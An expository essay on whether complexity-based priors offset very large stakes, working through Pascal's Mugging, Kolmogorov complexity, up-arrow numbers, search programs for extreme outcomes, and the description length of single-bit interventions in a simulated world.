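# Do low probability and high utility cancel out? Complexity-based priors and short programs with very large effects

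## The question, and how complexity sets a probability

A complexity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in, and it favours simple ones. Each hypothesis is written as the shortest computer program that expresses it, and its probability halves with every extra bit in that program. Decision theorists combine such probabilities with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. They rank acts by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers. This method becomes problematic when a hypothesis is very improbable but puts a great deal at stake. Far-fetched hypotheses can carry much weight in a decision only if stakes sometimes grow faster than probability shrinks. Some short programs do have very large effects, and a short program that alters another computation, perhaps by flipping a single bit in it, might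 have effects far out of proportion to its length. The debate over whether the complexity penalty is large enough to offset the stakes began in 2007 and has taken place mainly in mathematical papers and forum posts.

The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The Matrix here is our own world, imagined as a simulation on someone else's computer.

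The arrows are Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give 3↑↑↑3, a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high, which has far more decimal digits than the known universe has atoms. Four arrows give 3↑↑↑↑3, the last number in a sequence that starts with 3 and has 3↑↑↑3 members, where each number after the first is a tower of threes whose height is the previous number.

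Yudkowsky granted that the threat is much less probable than its wording suggests. "Magic powers" is a short phrase in English, but a program has to specify that our world is a simulation, that the environment running it can simulate finite machines of any size, and that the stranger has a special place in the simulation's workings and stays in touch with an operator outside. Each bit needed to specify this halves the probability. But he argued that this does not lower the probability nearly enough to offset a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if 3↑↑↑↑3 were multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1, the result would still be, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

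A far smaller number, a tower of four threes, is enough to show why. It has about 3.6 trillion digits. The Bible has a few million characters, so the multiplication removes a few million digits and leaves about 3.6 trillion.

He wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he could not say which rule made refusing right. He worried partly about an artificial intelligence built to calculate with a bounded version of this prior. A person would dismiss the stranger, but such a system would act on whatever figure it calculated. He considered penalizing hypotheses for running time and memory as well as length, called that a hack, and left the problem open.

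### Programs as descriptions

The prior relies on the idea that a program can describe its output. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them one at a time, at four bits per digit, takes forty billion bits. If the recipient has a computer, the sender can instead send a single line containing a formula for π and the number of digits wanted. For a string with no pattern, the shortest program is roughly a print instruction followed by the string itself.

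To turn this into a measure, we have to choose a machine to run the programs, usually a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape, and all of them can be numbered. A universal one reads the number of another machine and then treats the rest of its input exactly as that machine would. An interpreter for an everyday programming language works in the same way. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the chosen universal machine output x and halt. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s. A string of bits can encode any digital object, including the history of a simulated world, so a hypothesis about the world can be treated as a program that computes such a history.

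Turning lengths into probabilities also requires programs to be self-delimiting. The machine reads a program bit by bit and must work out from those bits alone where the program ends. So no valid program can be the beginning of a longer valid program, because the machine would already have stopped. Without this condition, the total weight can be infinite. Suppose a machine ignores its input and always prints x. It has 2^n possible inputs of length n, each with a weight of 2^-n, so the inputs of each length add 1 to the total, and there are infinitely many lengths. Bédard explains that Solomonoff's first version of the prior had this defect.

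The weights of self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. If we put "0." in front of a program p, we get the start of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that begin with the bits of p fill an interval of length 2^-|p|, where |p| is the length of p. Two of these intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, which cannot happen with self-delimiting programs. Since the intervals don't overlap and all lie on a line of length 1, their total length is at most 1. For instance, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 take up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the line and fill it exactly.

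There is a natural way to read these weights. Suppose that the machine gets its bits from coin flips. The chance that it reads exactly the program p is 2^-|p|, and the chance that it outputs x is the sum of those weights over every program that outputs x:

P(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all programs p with output x.

This is Solomonoff's universal prior. The shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x), and a result called the coding theorem shows that all the other programs for x raise the total by no more than a constant factor, the same for every x. So one can treat the prior as 2^-K(x) and lose only that factor. (The weights add up to less than 1, because some coin-flip programs never halt; one can rescale if a proper probability distribution is wanted.)

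A hypothesis becomes 1,024 times less probable for every ten bits in its shortest program. If that program has 332 bits, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 2^-332, or about 10^-100. A 332-bit program is short. It takes up less than 42 bytes, which is about half a line of text.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but lower bounds are harder to prove. Chaitin showed that any fixed system of axioms has a limit, set roughly by the complexity of the axioms, beyond which it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is higher, although this is true of all but finitely many strings. Bédard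 uses 5,000 bits as an illustrative complexity for the standard axioms of set theory. On that figure, nobody working from those axioms could prove that the stranger's story has a weight below about 10^-1505. A sceptic may well be right that the true weight is lower, but could not prove that it is anywhere near one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

### What a large number costs

Suppose a hypothesis implies that the fate of N people depends on what one does. Somewhere its program has to specify N. Writing N in binary takes about log2 N bits, and a self-delimiting program also has to convey how long the number is, which adds a smaller term. A short guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the bound

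K(N) ≤ log2 N + 2 log2 log2 N,

up to a constant that depends on the machine. For a number of a hundred digits this comes to about 332 bits for the digits and 17 for the length, plus the constant.

Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own binary digits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−2) programs shorter than n−2 bits, so more than three quarters of the strings cannot be compressed by more than two bits. If K(N) is at least log2 N, the weight 2^-K(N) is at most 1/N, and the product of N and its weight is at most 1. A stranger who threatened a typical hundred-digit number of people, and read out all hundred digits, would therefore gain nothing from the size of the number, because its long description lowers the probability enough to offset the higher stakes.

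Towers behave differently, because a program for a tower of k twos need only contain k and an instruction to keep exponentiating. Bédard puts its length at no more than log2 k bits plus a constant (the self-delimiting version is slightly longer). A tower of five twos is 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Increasing the height from five to ten adds about one bit to the description of k, which roughly halves the probability, but the resulting number has so many digits that even the digit count would be impossible to write down.

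People have investigated, for its own sake, how short such programs can get. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number. The program is written in the lambda calculus, a minimal language consisting only of functions. Graham's number is the last in a series of 64 numbers. The first is 3↑↑↑↑3, and in each later one the number of arrows between the threes equals the previous number. With two more bits, the program becomes a self-delimiting one for a closely related language. In that language, a number far larger than the stranger's therefore has a weight of at least 2^-51, or about 4 in 10^16, which is the probability of getting one particular sequence of heads and tails in 51 coin tosses.

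The number N is only part of the stranger's story. Let A be the length of a program for the rest, which includes the simulation, the operator outside it and the stranger's link to him. The full hypothesis then needs at most about A + K(N) bits, so its probability is at least about 2^-A times 2^-K(N). A does not depend on N. Yudkowsky's Bible-length fraction corresponds to an A of ten million bits or more, but when N is a tower of exponents, the product of N and the probability is still enormous. The stranger can always name a taller tower, which adds only a few bits to the program.

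This calculation assumes that badness is proportional to the number of deaths, without any ceiling, and that a hypothesis's prior probability depends only on the length of its description, not on the size of what it describes. A reader can block the argument here by rejecting either assumption. Accepting both leads to the same mismatch on a larger scale, because this mismatch also underlies a theorem on when the expected utility summed over all hypotheses fails to converge.

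### The choice of machine

K(x) depends on the machine, and so does the prior. The invariance theorem limits how much K(x) can vary between universal machines. If one universal machine can simulate another with a translation program of c bits, its shortest description of any string is at most c bits longer than the other machine's. Mathematicians usually ignore c because it depends only on the two machines and becomes negligible for long enough strings.

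The constant c can make a great deal of difference to a prior, because it ends up in an exponent. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews sixty years of attempts to settle on a machine. Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could make the choice in a non-arbitrary way, but guessed that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin objected in 1977 that complexity often appears in the exponent of important expressions, where only a constant of some tens of bits would be tolerable. He proposed a concrete machine that he thought might come close to this. Nobody seems to have used it since, and much the same is true of a machine Chaitin based on the programming language LISP. The review's own rough estimate is between 10^4 and 10^5 bits, which is higher than Kolmogorov's.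 It is based on the fact that an interpreter for a language of moderate size once fitted into several kilobytes.

A shift of 300 bits multiplies or divides a probability weight by about 10^90, and a shift of 10,000 bits does so by about 10^3010. Even two very simple formalisms can give noticeably different program lengths. By Tromp's count, the smallest Turing machine known to exceed Graham's number takes 168 bits, compared with 49 bits in the lambda calculus.

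A stricter definition does not narrow the choice either. Solomonoff required that the machine be able to imitate any other when a fixed string is put in front of the other machine's programs, which is a stronger requirement than Kolmogorov's. Bauwens and colleagues prove that the stronger requirement leaves the set of admissible complexity functions unchanged, both for K and for the older version without self-delimiting programs. They also show how to rebuild a machine so that a hundred or so operations of one's choosing take at most ten bits each. They see no practical hope of a formal standard for a related use of complexity, testing whether data could have come from chance, because the precision it would need is unattainable.

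This matters a lot for anyone who wants an actual number for the probability that a particular stranger is telling the truth, because the definition of K doesn't supply one. It matters much less for the comparison of growth rates. A factor of 10^3010, or even of 10^30,103, is fixed once the machine is fixed, and the stranger can exceed it by adding another level to the tower. Someone could contrive a machine that needs a long program to describe 3↑↑↑↑3 in particular, but no machine needs long programs to describe all tall towers.

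### Two meanings of "cancel out"

People who say that low probability and high utility cancel out may mean either of two things. The first claim, about size, is that probability falls at least as fast as utility grows, so their product stays bounded however extreme the hypothesis. This held for the typical hundred-digit number and failed for towers. The second claim, about sign, is that for every hypothesis on which an act brings a huge gain, there is an equally probable one on which the same act brings an equal loss, so the two offset each other. Neither claim implies the other, because gains and losses could offset perfectly even if the products grew without limit, and the products could stay small while all favouring the same act.

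The claim about sign draws its appeal from the fact that a choice depends only on differences. If h stands for a hypothesis, the case for paying the stranger is

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = Σ P(h) × [U(pay, h) − U(refuse, h)],

where EU is expected utility and U(pay, h) is the utility of paying if h is true. A hypothesis on which 3↑↑↑↑3 people die whatever one does adds nothing to this sum. Vast stakes matter to the decision only if the act changes the outcome, and then only in so far as the changes for the better outweigh those for the worse.

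An early commenter under Yudkowsky's post made this objection. The commenter said that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause near-infinite suffering in some world outside ours, yet nobody avoids typing it, because nothing makes that more likely than the opposite. The commenter asked why refusing the stranger should make deaths more likely rather than less. Another commenter answered that the stranger said it would, and that people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

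If that is even slightly right, the offset is imperfect, and with stakes this large, even a tiny imbalance can leave a huge expected effect. Let d be the probability that the people die if one refuses, minus the probability that they die if one pays. Paying then saves d × 3↑↑↑↑3 lives on average. That average is below one life only if d is smaller than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3, so it is not enough for the two probabilities to agree to a million decimal places.

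Yudkowsky contrasted this with Pascal's original wager, in which the believer could gain an infinite reward. A critic of that wager can answer that for every god who rewards belief there is another who punishes it, and since the stakes are all infinite, it is easy to claim that they balance. Finite stakes have definite sizes, so one has to compare the probabilities. Yudkowsky expected a system that took its complexities seriously to act on whatever tiny difference remained.

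The dependence on the universal machine is a bigger problem here. "He kills them if I refuse" and "he kills them if I pay" have programs of nearly equal length, and which is slightly shorter may depend on the machine. A constant that doesn't matter when comparing growth rates could then determine the sign of d, unless the evidence about how people who make threats behave is strong enough to settle it.

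## How a short program can reach an extreme outcome

A short phrase like "3↑↑↑↑3 units of suffering" can name a huge number, but a utility function applies to states of the world, and a complete description of a world with that much suffering might be extremely long. If it were long enough, the complexity penalty would make that world improbable enough to offset the stakes. So we need to know how many bits it takes to specify an extremely good or bad outcome, not just a large number.

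### The case for cancellation

Suppose there are 2^n possible outcomes. Identifying one by yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining possibilities takes n questions, or n bits. Some outcomes may have shorter descriptions, but the weights of self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1, so an outcome that takes more than an even share of 2^-n leaves less for the others. The average description length over all the outcomes therefore can't fall below n bits.

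If 2^n outcomes are ranked from best to worst and one is drawn uniformly at random, the chance of drawing the best is 2^-n. Halving the number of acceptable outcomes halves the chance of drawing one of them, and selecting one deliberately takes one more bit of information. Someone who wants a result in the best millionth has to supply about 20 bits or rely on a one-in-a-million chance.

A blind draw also limits how much rare outcomes can contribute. Suppose that no outcome has a negative value and that the average value is 5. Then at most one outcome in 200,000 can be worth a million or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 5. For any average m, the share of outcomes worth at least N is at most m/N. The chance of getting at least N, multiplied by N, therefore never exceeds m, so the low probability cancels out the large size.

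### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses this way of counting to measure how strongly a process steers towards some outcomes rather than others. The optimisation power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the process's preferences as the one it reached. A review of such measures, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which takes 2 bits because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. If the outcomes were not equally likely to begin with, the fraction weights them by a default distribution, which is what one would expect if nobody acted.

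Yudkowsky notes that getting a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion shuffles. A trillion is only about 2^40, so such a play represents much more than 40 bits.

Optimisation power depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on the size of their utilities. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch whose position decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who doesn't know how the switch is set forces it into the safe position. This achieves the better of two outcomes, so the act has 1 bit of optimisation power. It would also have 1 bit if the switch only controlled a reading lamp.

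*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that takes the size of the utilities into account but doesn't find a satisfactory one. The difficulty is that utilities have no natural unit, since multiplying all of them by ten changes no preferences. John Wentworth proposed converting a utility function into a probability distribution that gives each outcome x a weight proportional to 2^U(x). One unit of expected utility then corresponds to one bit. But multiplying the utilities by ten also multiplies the bits by ten, although the agent still wants the same things to the same degree.

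A ranking of outcomes doesn't measure how large the stakes are, and the argument from averages is weaker than it looks. If the best of 2^1000 outcomes is worth 3↑↑↑↑3 and none is worth less than zero, the average is at least 3↑↑↑↑3 divided by 2^1000, which for practical purposes is still 3↑↑↑↑3. The product of N and its probability is still below the average, but an average that large doesn't usefully limit it.

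Optimisation power has a more basic problem as a measure of improbability. Yudkowsky defines it as how surprising a result would be if there were no optimisation process around. A 1,000-bit result is nearly impossible by chance, so it is strong evidence that something brought it about. (This inference depends on what an optimiser would have done. A commenter pointed out that if any optimiser would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one.) A complexity prior includes hypotheses in which an optimiser is at work, and their probability depends on the length of the optimiser's description, which may have little to do with how narrow a target it hits.

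Chess shows how much optimisation power can grow while a program's length barely changes. Yudkowsky remarks that programmers had to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, only once, although it has to search afresh in every game. Suppose that random moves would beat a grandmaster once in 2^100 games. Then one win represents 100 bits of optimisation power, and a thousand wins in a row represent 100,000 bits. The program stays the same length, apart from the few bits needed to specify the number of games.

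### Searching instead of naming

Wei Dai applied this idea to the stranger's threat in 2010. Nick Tarleton, commenting on Yudkowsky's original post, had suggested a purer form of the puzzle, in which the stranger threatens to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, measured by the victim's own utility function, instead of killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010), a forum user called komponisto answered that such an outcome should be far more complex than the number 3↑↑↑↑3. The utility function works on low-level descriptions of the world, and although the stranger can easily talk about an enormous disutility, doing so hardly changes the world.

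Wei Dai replied with a program that works on those low-level descriptions. It lists every possible outcome in a fixed order, for instance as strings of bits with the shortest first. It calculates the utility of each one, stops at the first whose utility is at least N, and prints it. (For a threat, it stops at the first outcome with a utility of −N or lower.) The program doesn't contain a description of the outcome. It contains a way to calculate U, the number N, and a few instructions for the loop. If x is the outcome it prints, then

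K(x) ≤ K(U) + K(N) + c,

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the utility function and c is a constant that covers the loop. The prior therefore gives outcomes worth at least N a total probability of at least 2^-(K(U) + K(N) + c).

The program can use a description of the victim's brain instead of a neatly written utility function. In Wei Dai's version, it searches until it finds a scenario to which that brain assigns a utility of −3↑↑↑↑3. He concluded that a prior of 2^-(K(brain) + K(3↑↑↑↑3)) is not nearly small enough to solve the problem. Another commenter in the same thread described this as a theorem about computable functions in general, with utility as one case.

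The argument requires that some outcome be worth N, because otherwise the search runs forever and prints nothing. It also requires the utility function to be computable, meaning that some program can calculate the utility of any given outcome. komponisto replied that a utility function tied to Kolmogorov complexity would not be computable, and Wei Dai accepted that his argument fails in that case.

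A toy example has a thousand on-off switches, with 2^1000 possible settings, and a short rule that scores each setting. The rule might reward some groups of switches for agreeing and others for differing, with a simple formula determining which groups are which. Many of these conditions conflict, and the one setting with the highest score may look like the results of a thousand coin tosses. Setting the switches at random would produce it with probability 2^-1000, or about 1 in 10^301.

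Now suppose a 200-bit program can hold the rule, the number 1,000 and an instruction to try every setting and print the best. A machine fed with coin flips reads exactly that program with probability 2^-200, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10^60. This exceeds the chance of picking the best setting at random by a factor of 2^800, or about 7 × 10^240. The best setting therefore has a prior probability of at least 2^-200, even though reaching it takes 1,000 bits of optimisation power.

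The complexity prior includes the blind draw. A short program that copies the next thousand bits of its input gives every setting the same weight, a little under 2^-1000. The search program adds 2^-200 to the weight of one particular setting. The counting argument is wrong because it assumes the blind draw is the whole prior.

The probability of a utility of *at least* N can be much larger than the complexity of N suggests, because the search can use any simpler number above N as its threshold. For example, specifying a typical hundred-digit number takes about 332 bits, so if a program had to contain every digit, a stranger who read the number out would gain nothing from its size. But 10^100 is larger than any hundred-digit number and has a short description, so a search with 10^100 as its threshold can find an outcome worth more than the stranger's number without specifying its digits.

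Someone deciding whether to pay also needs hypotheses that fit what they have seen so far and on which paying makes a difference. The search can include both conditions by listing pairs of histories, one for each choice, skipping the pairs that contradict the person's observations, and stopping at the first pair in which paying is better by N. Including the observations lengthens the program by an amount that doesn't depend on N. A program that searches for a pair in which paying is worse by N is about as short. This matters for whether possible gains and losses cancel each other, but not for whether an outcome's low probability cancels its large utility.

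A machine that tried 10^18 switch settings a second would need about 10^283 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out running time, because K counts only the bits in a program. Optimisation power leaves it out too, and a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure doesn't count the number of trials. In reply to a different comment, Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate matter, because a problem that is easy for one kind of search may be too hard for another. The standard complexity prior doesn't penalise running time, so readers who find it absurd to give weight to a search that nobody could ever run have a reason to want a prior that does.

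### If human values are complicated

komponisto suspected that the puzzle rests on a false impression of simplicity, which comes from forgetting how complicated human values are. Many writers on the same forum would agree about the values. An entry in its wiki, *Complexity of value*, states the thesis that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, so that no few simple rules sum them up. It adds that leaving out even a small part could lead to results most people would find unacceptable, much as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly doesn't get you someone 90% like your friend.

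If that is right, K(U) is large, perhaps millions of bits. At ten million bits, the penalty is about as severe as Yudkowsky's Bible-length fraction, but a tower of four threes easily outweighs it. The penalty doesn't grow with the stakes, because U stays the same while N grows.

A much harsher penalty doesn't change the result. If U takes a quadrillion bits, the penalty removes about 300 trillion digits, which is more than a tower of four threes has. But a tower of five threes is still far too large for the penalty to offset, because the *number* of its digits is itself a number with 3.6 trillion digits. The extra level adds at most a few bits to the program. The penalty could offset such growth only if the utility function became more complex as the outcomes became more extreme, which a single fixed program for U can't do.

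The search may not need all of U, because any test will do if only outcomes worth at least N can pass it. Suppose someone thinks that each additional happy life adds at least some fixed amount of value, even if the lives are identical. The program then needs a description of one such life, in a setting where nothing else goes badly wrong, and the number of copies. This could be much shorter than a full description of what that person values. This example assumes that identical lives keep adding value, which many people reject. But most human wants are easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, and the few that are not may be much simpler to describe than all human wants together.

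Complicated values can also favour a simple outcome. An alien could have every human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else. Its utility function would be slightly more complex than a human's, but the outcome it ranked highest would be a single pattern repeated everywhere.

The program can be short even though the alien needs interstellar travel, nuclear fusion and a great deal of other engineering to get there. All of that looks complex in the everyday sense, but complexity here means the number of bits needed to describe something. A particular civilisation that has spread through a galaxy may take an enormous number of bits to describe, because its history is full of accidents. "The first civilisation on the list that fills its galaxy" takes far fewer, provided that the list contains one.

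The four-colour theorem is a less fanciful example. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The theorem fits into a sentence, but the known proofs depend on computers to check hundreds of cases. A short program can list all possible proofs in order and stop at the first one that establishes the theorem. The proof it prints therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, even if it fills a thousand pages. More generally, if a simple problem has solutions that a program can recognise, at least one of them is simple in this technical sense, even if many others are complex.

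### What a short program cannot reach

The counting argument still holds for typical outcomes when programs can search. At most 2^200 self-delimiting programs have 200 bits or fewer, so programs of that length can print at most 2^200 of the 2^1000 switch settings, or a fraction of 2^-800. Nearly all the other settings need a program close to a thousand bits long, however it is written. The winning setting is an exception because a short program can specify it as "the best one".

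The same reasoning applies to every position in the ranking. To print the setting ranked r, a program can sort all the settings by score and count down to r. This takes about K(r) bits on top of the rule and the sorting instructions. Most values of r are numbers of about 300 digits with no pattern, and they take nearly a thousand bits to specify. First and last place take almost none. Given the rule, the best and worst outcomes therefore have some of the shortest descriptions, much shorter than that of a typical outcome somewhere in the middle.

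The output of a short program is simple by definition, because the program is a short description of it, though it may not look simple. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) with a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. After a set number of generations, the program prints the highest-scoring organism. Its biology may be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program. Selecting the best of 10^44 organisms already amounts to about 146 bits of optimisation power compared with picking one at random. A program that simulates vastly more organisms need only be a few bits longer.

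If someone made a few million random changes to the simulation from outside, its complexity would rise sharply, because an exact description would have to list them. Changes that follow a criterion add only as much complexity as the criterion itself. Yudkowsky concludes that a closed system without a source of randomness can never gain Kolmogorov complexity. This needs a small correction, because describing the system after t steps also requires specifying t, which can add up to about K(t) bits.

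He then imagines a 400-bit program that computes a universe so large that writing down its size requires up-arrow notation. Life evolves there, civilisations spread and share knowledge for an unimaginably long time, and all of this has a complexity of 400 bits. The figure is an illustration, and nobody has shown that 400 bits would be enough. But if some short program does compute such a universe, it produces an immense amount of whatever happens there, good or bad, without searching for anything.

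A short program can output that whole universe, but it can't output most of the universe's parts separately. Yudkowsky points out that a program for the Earth alone would have to be much longer than one for the entire universe around it. The program for the Earth has to specify the planet's location as well as the universe's laws, and in a large enough universe the description of the location is far longer than the laws.

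## What it costs to describe a change to another computation

Location also determines how many bits it takes to describe an intervention, which is a change that something outside a computation makes to its state or its text. The smallest intervention flips a single bit. Suppose a program W computes the history of a world step by step. A hypothesis with an intervention might then be "run W, flip bit i at step t, and carry on by W's usual rules". To turn this into a program, one needs W, an address that says which bit to flip and when, and some code that runs W one step at a time, makes the change and resumes. That code is the same for every W. If x is the altered history and a is the address, then

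K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(a | W) + c,

where K(a | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the address when it has W to work with, and c is the length of the extra code.

The consequences of the flip don't appear in this sum, because the program computes them. A program for a world generates its people from laws and a starting state, so if a flip alters a billion lives, running the program produces the altered lives too. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* thought that a proper hypothesis has to describe every person in detail, so that its length grows at least in proportion to the number of people, and that the right reply to the stranger is to ask him to describe his victims one by one. That would be correct if hypotheses were lists of facts, but here they are programs.

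So the length of a flip's description depends on how hard the flip is to locate, whatever happens afterwards. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the same thread, that physics allows small events to have large effects, such as the first molecule that copied itself in the seas of the early Earth. He also noted that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't call this improbable just because it would kill so many people. Likewise, two neighbouring bits have addresses of about the same length, even if flipping only one of them would lead to life.

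### An early version of the argument

An early version of the bit-flipping argument appears in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. A commenter first claimed that a program in which the stranger's threat is real must be about log2(3↑↑↑↑3) bits longer than a program for known physics. This would have settled the matter by giving the threat a weight of around 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Another commenter objected that 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description. The first then withdrew the claim, blaming scope insensitivity (a failure to respond to how large a number is), and gave a new example.

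In the example, an artificial intelligence is about to save a drowning child, and the program that runs the universe contains an extra line. If the AI saves the child, the line sets every bit of a data structure with 3↑↑↑↑3 entries to zero, which kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and sends the AI proof. Otherwise the program runs as normal. The commenter pointed out that swapping the two branches gives an equally long line with the opposite effect, and concluded that the AI should give both versions equal weight. This argument concerns whether the expected effect is good or bad. But the example also suggests that a single line of code could separate an ordinary world from a catastrophic one, which counts against the idea that low probability cancels out the size of the effect.

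The commenter didn't count the bits in that line, which needs more of them than the English wording suggests. For "AI saves child", the program needs a test that picks out one event in an enormous world. It also needs the location of the data structure, which the comment gives only as "over there". An intervention matters to a decision only if it depends on what someone does, so the program has to specify a trigger as well as a target.

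The trigger may take fewer bits to describe of the two. Even without an intervention, a hypothesis that predicts what a person will observe has to specify where in the world that person is. Code that responds to the person's actions can reuse this information and only has to add which action triggers the intervention. The string QWERTYUIOP from the early objection takes about 47 bits to pick out from all strings of ten letters. It may take fewer if the program can refer to the top row of letters on the person's keyboard.

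### An arbitrary address

In this example, whose figures are only illustrative, the world is a cube of 2^300 cells, with 2^100 along each side, and each cell holds one bit. The world runs for 2^100 steps, so its history contains 2^400 cell-steps (one cell at one moment), or about 2.6 × 10^120. If at most one unit of utility depends on each cell-step, no change to this world can gain or lose more than 2^400 units.

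The constant c lowers the weight of every flip by the same factor, so we can leave it out for now. We can also leave out the bits needed to describe W if W is the world we already think we live in. A flip that hasn't happened yet leaves all past observations unchanged, so W and W with a flip still to come keep the ratio of probabilities that the prior gave them.

Specifying an arbitrary flip takes 300 bits for the cell and 100 for the step. Its weight relative to the unaltered world is 2^-400, and it can change the total utility by at most 2^400, so the product is at most 1. In a world with twice as many cell-steps, a flip could change the utility by twice as much, but its address would need one more bit, so the product would still be at most 1. For a single flip at an arbitrary address, low probability and high utility cancel out in size, as they did for the typical hundred-digit number.

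Clever coding can change this for only a few addresses, because most can't be compressed much. Fewer than one in a thousand can be described in under 390 bits, and on any machine, at most 1,024 flips have descriptions of ten bits or less.

### An address that a rule picks out

The length of an address also came up in *Pascal's Mugging*, where the address was a person's location in the universe. Wei Dai counted a person's complexity as the complexity of the universe plus the information needed to locate that person in it, and proposed giving people less moral weight the more complex they are in this sense. In a simple classical universe, a person's location is a set of coordinates in space and time. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if he put a large, uniquely structured arrow in orbit, pointing at himself. A very simple program could then find him by scanning the universe for the arrow, without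 using any coordinates.

Wei Dai called this a more serious problem for his proposal than some others, but noted that the arrow would benefit everyone nearby almost as much. Once a program can find a landmark, it needs only about 20 more bits to specify any of the million cells around it.

Interventions can use landmarks in the same way. "Flip the bit at the first place where pattern F appears" requires a test for F, an order in which to scan the cells, and a few instructions. Suppose these take 60 bits. The flip then has a weight of 2^-60, or about 1 in 10^18. If it affects 2^400 units of utility, weight times utility is 2^340, or about 2 × 10^102. In a world with twice as many cell-steps, this product could double, because the rule would stay the same length.

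A short rule takes fewer bits than coordinates when the pattern it searches for is simple to describe but rare. Suppose the contents of the cells look like coin tosses. A particular 60-bit sequence with no structure turns up after about 2^60 cells on average, so the rule leads to a place near the start of the scan, and specifying that position directly would also take about 60 bits. A run of 350 ones is easy to describe, but the program would have to check about 2^351 cells before it found one, which takes it to around step 2^51. A molecule that copies itself or an arrow in orbit might also be simple to describe but rare, because a world's laws might produce such a thing only after a very long time.

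Very few places can be described this briefly, but the product of probability and utility can be large if a flip at just one of them has large effects.

The true figure could be much higher than 60 bits. On some universal machines, the rule and the constant c might together need more than 400 bits, which would put the product below 1 in this world. But in a world with 2^1,000,000 cell-steps, even a rule of 100,000 bits would leave a product of up to 2^900,000. If W is a world other than ours, its length adds another fixed number of bits.

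### A flip chosen by search

A rule like "the first place where F appears" doesn't depend on the consequences of the flip. A program can instead run W once for every possible flip, score each resulting history with a utility function U, and keep the flip with the best score. This is the earlier search for an extreme outcome, with flips as the candidates. If U and the loop take 200 bits and the best flip gains close to 2^400 units, the product is near 2^200. That is far less than for the 60-bit rule, but the extra 140 bits ensure that the chosen flip scores highest under U.

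Giving the coordinates of the best flip can take fewer bits than describing a search for it. In this world, the coordinates of any flip take 400 bits. If U takes ten million bits to describe, as human values might, the coordinates are much shorter. A program that used them would contain nothing about why the flip is good. Describing a search takes fewer bits only when an arbitrary address is longer than the description of U. In a world with 2^(10^9) cell-steps, coordinates take a billion bits, so a search with a ten-million-bit utility function is about 99% shorter.

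The search program computes all the altered histories, including the terrible ones, and it isn't obvious that only the chosen one should count. Another commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* described a program that runs all possible programs, one step of each in turn, and asked whether running it would bring every computable universe into existence. One reply was that a simulation only reveals what is true of a possible world and adds no happiness or suffering. If that is wrong, a program that tries every flip produces the worst history as well as the best, and selecting one doesn't undo what happened in the others. The calculation above assigns the program's weight to its output, so it counts only the selected history.

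### One flip, or any flip like it

Probability and utility cancelled out for a single flip at an arbitrary address, which the hypothesis specified exactly. The chance that *some* flip with a similar effect occurs can be far higher. For example, a short program could read the next 400 bits of its input as an address and flip the bit there. Leaving out the constant c as before, each address has a weight of 2^-400, so all 2^400 addresses together have a weight of 1.

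Suppose one flip in 1,024 affects half of all the utility at stake in this world. Each of these flips has a weight of 2^-400 and an effect of 2^399, so the product is only 1/2. But there are 2^390 of them, so their products add up to 2^389, which is more than the total from the 60-bit rule. The total stays small only if nearly all flips do very little or if the gains and losses offset each other.

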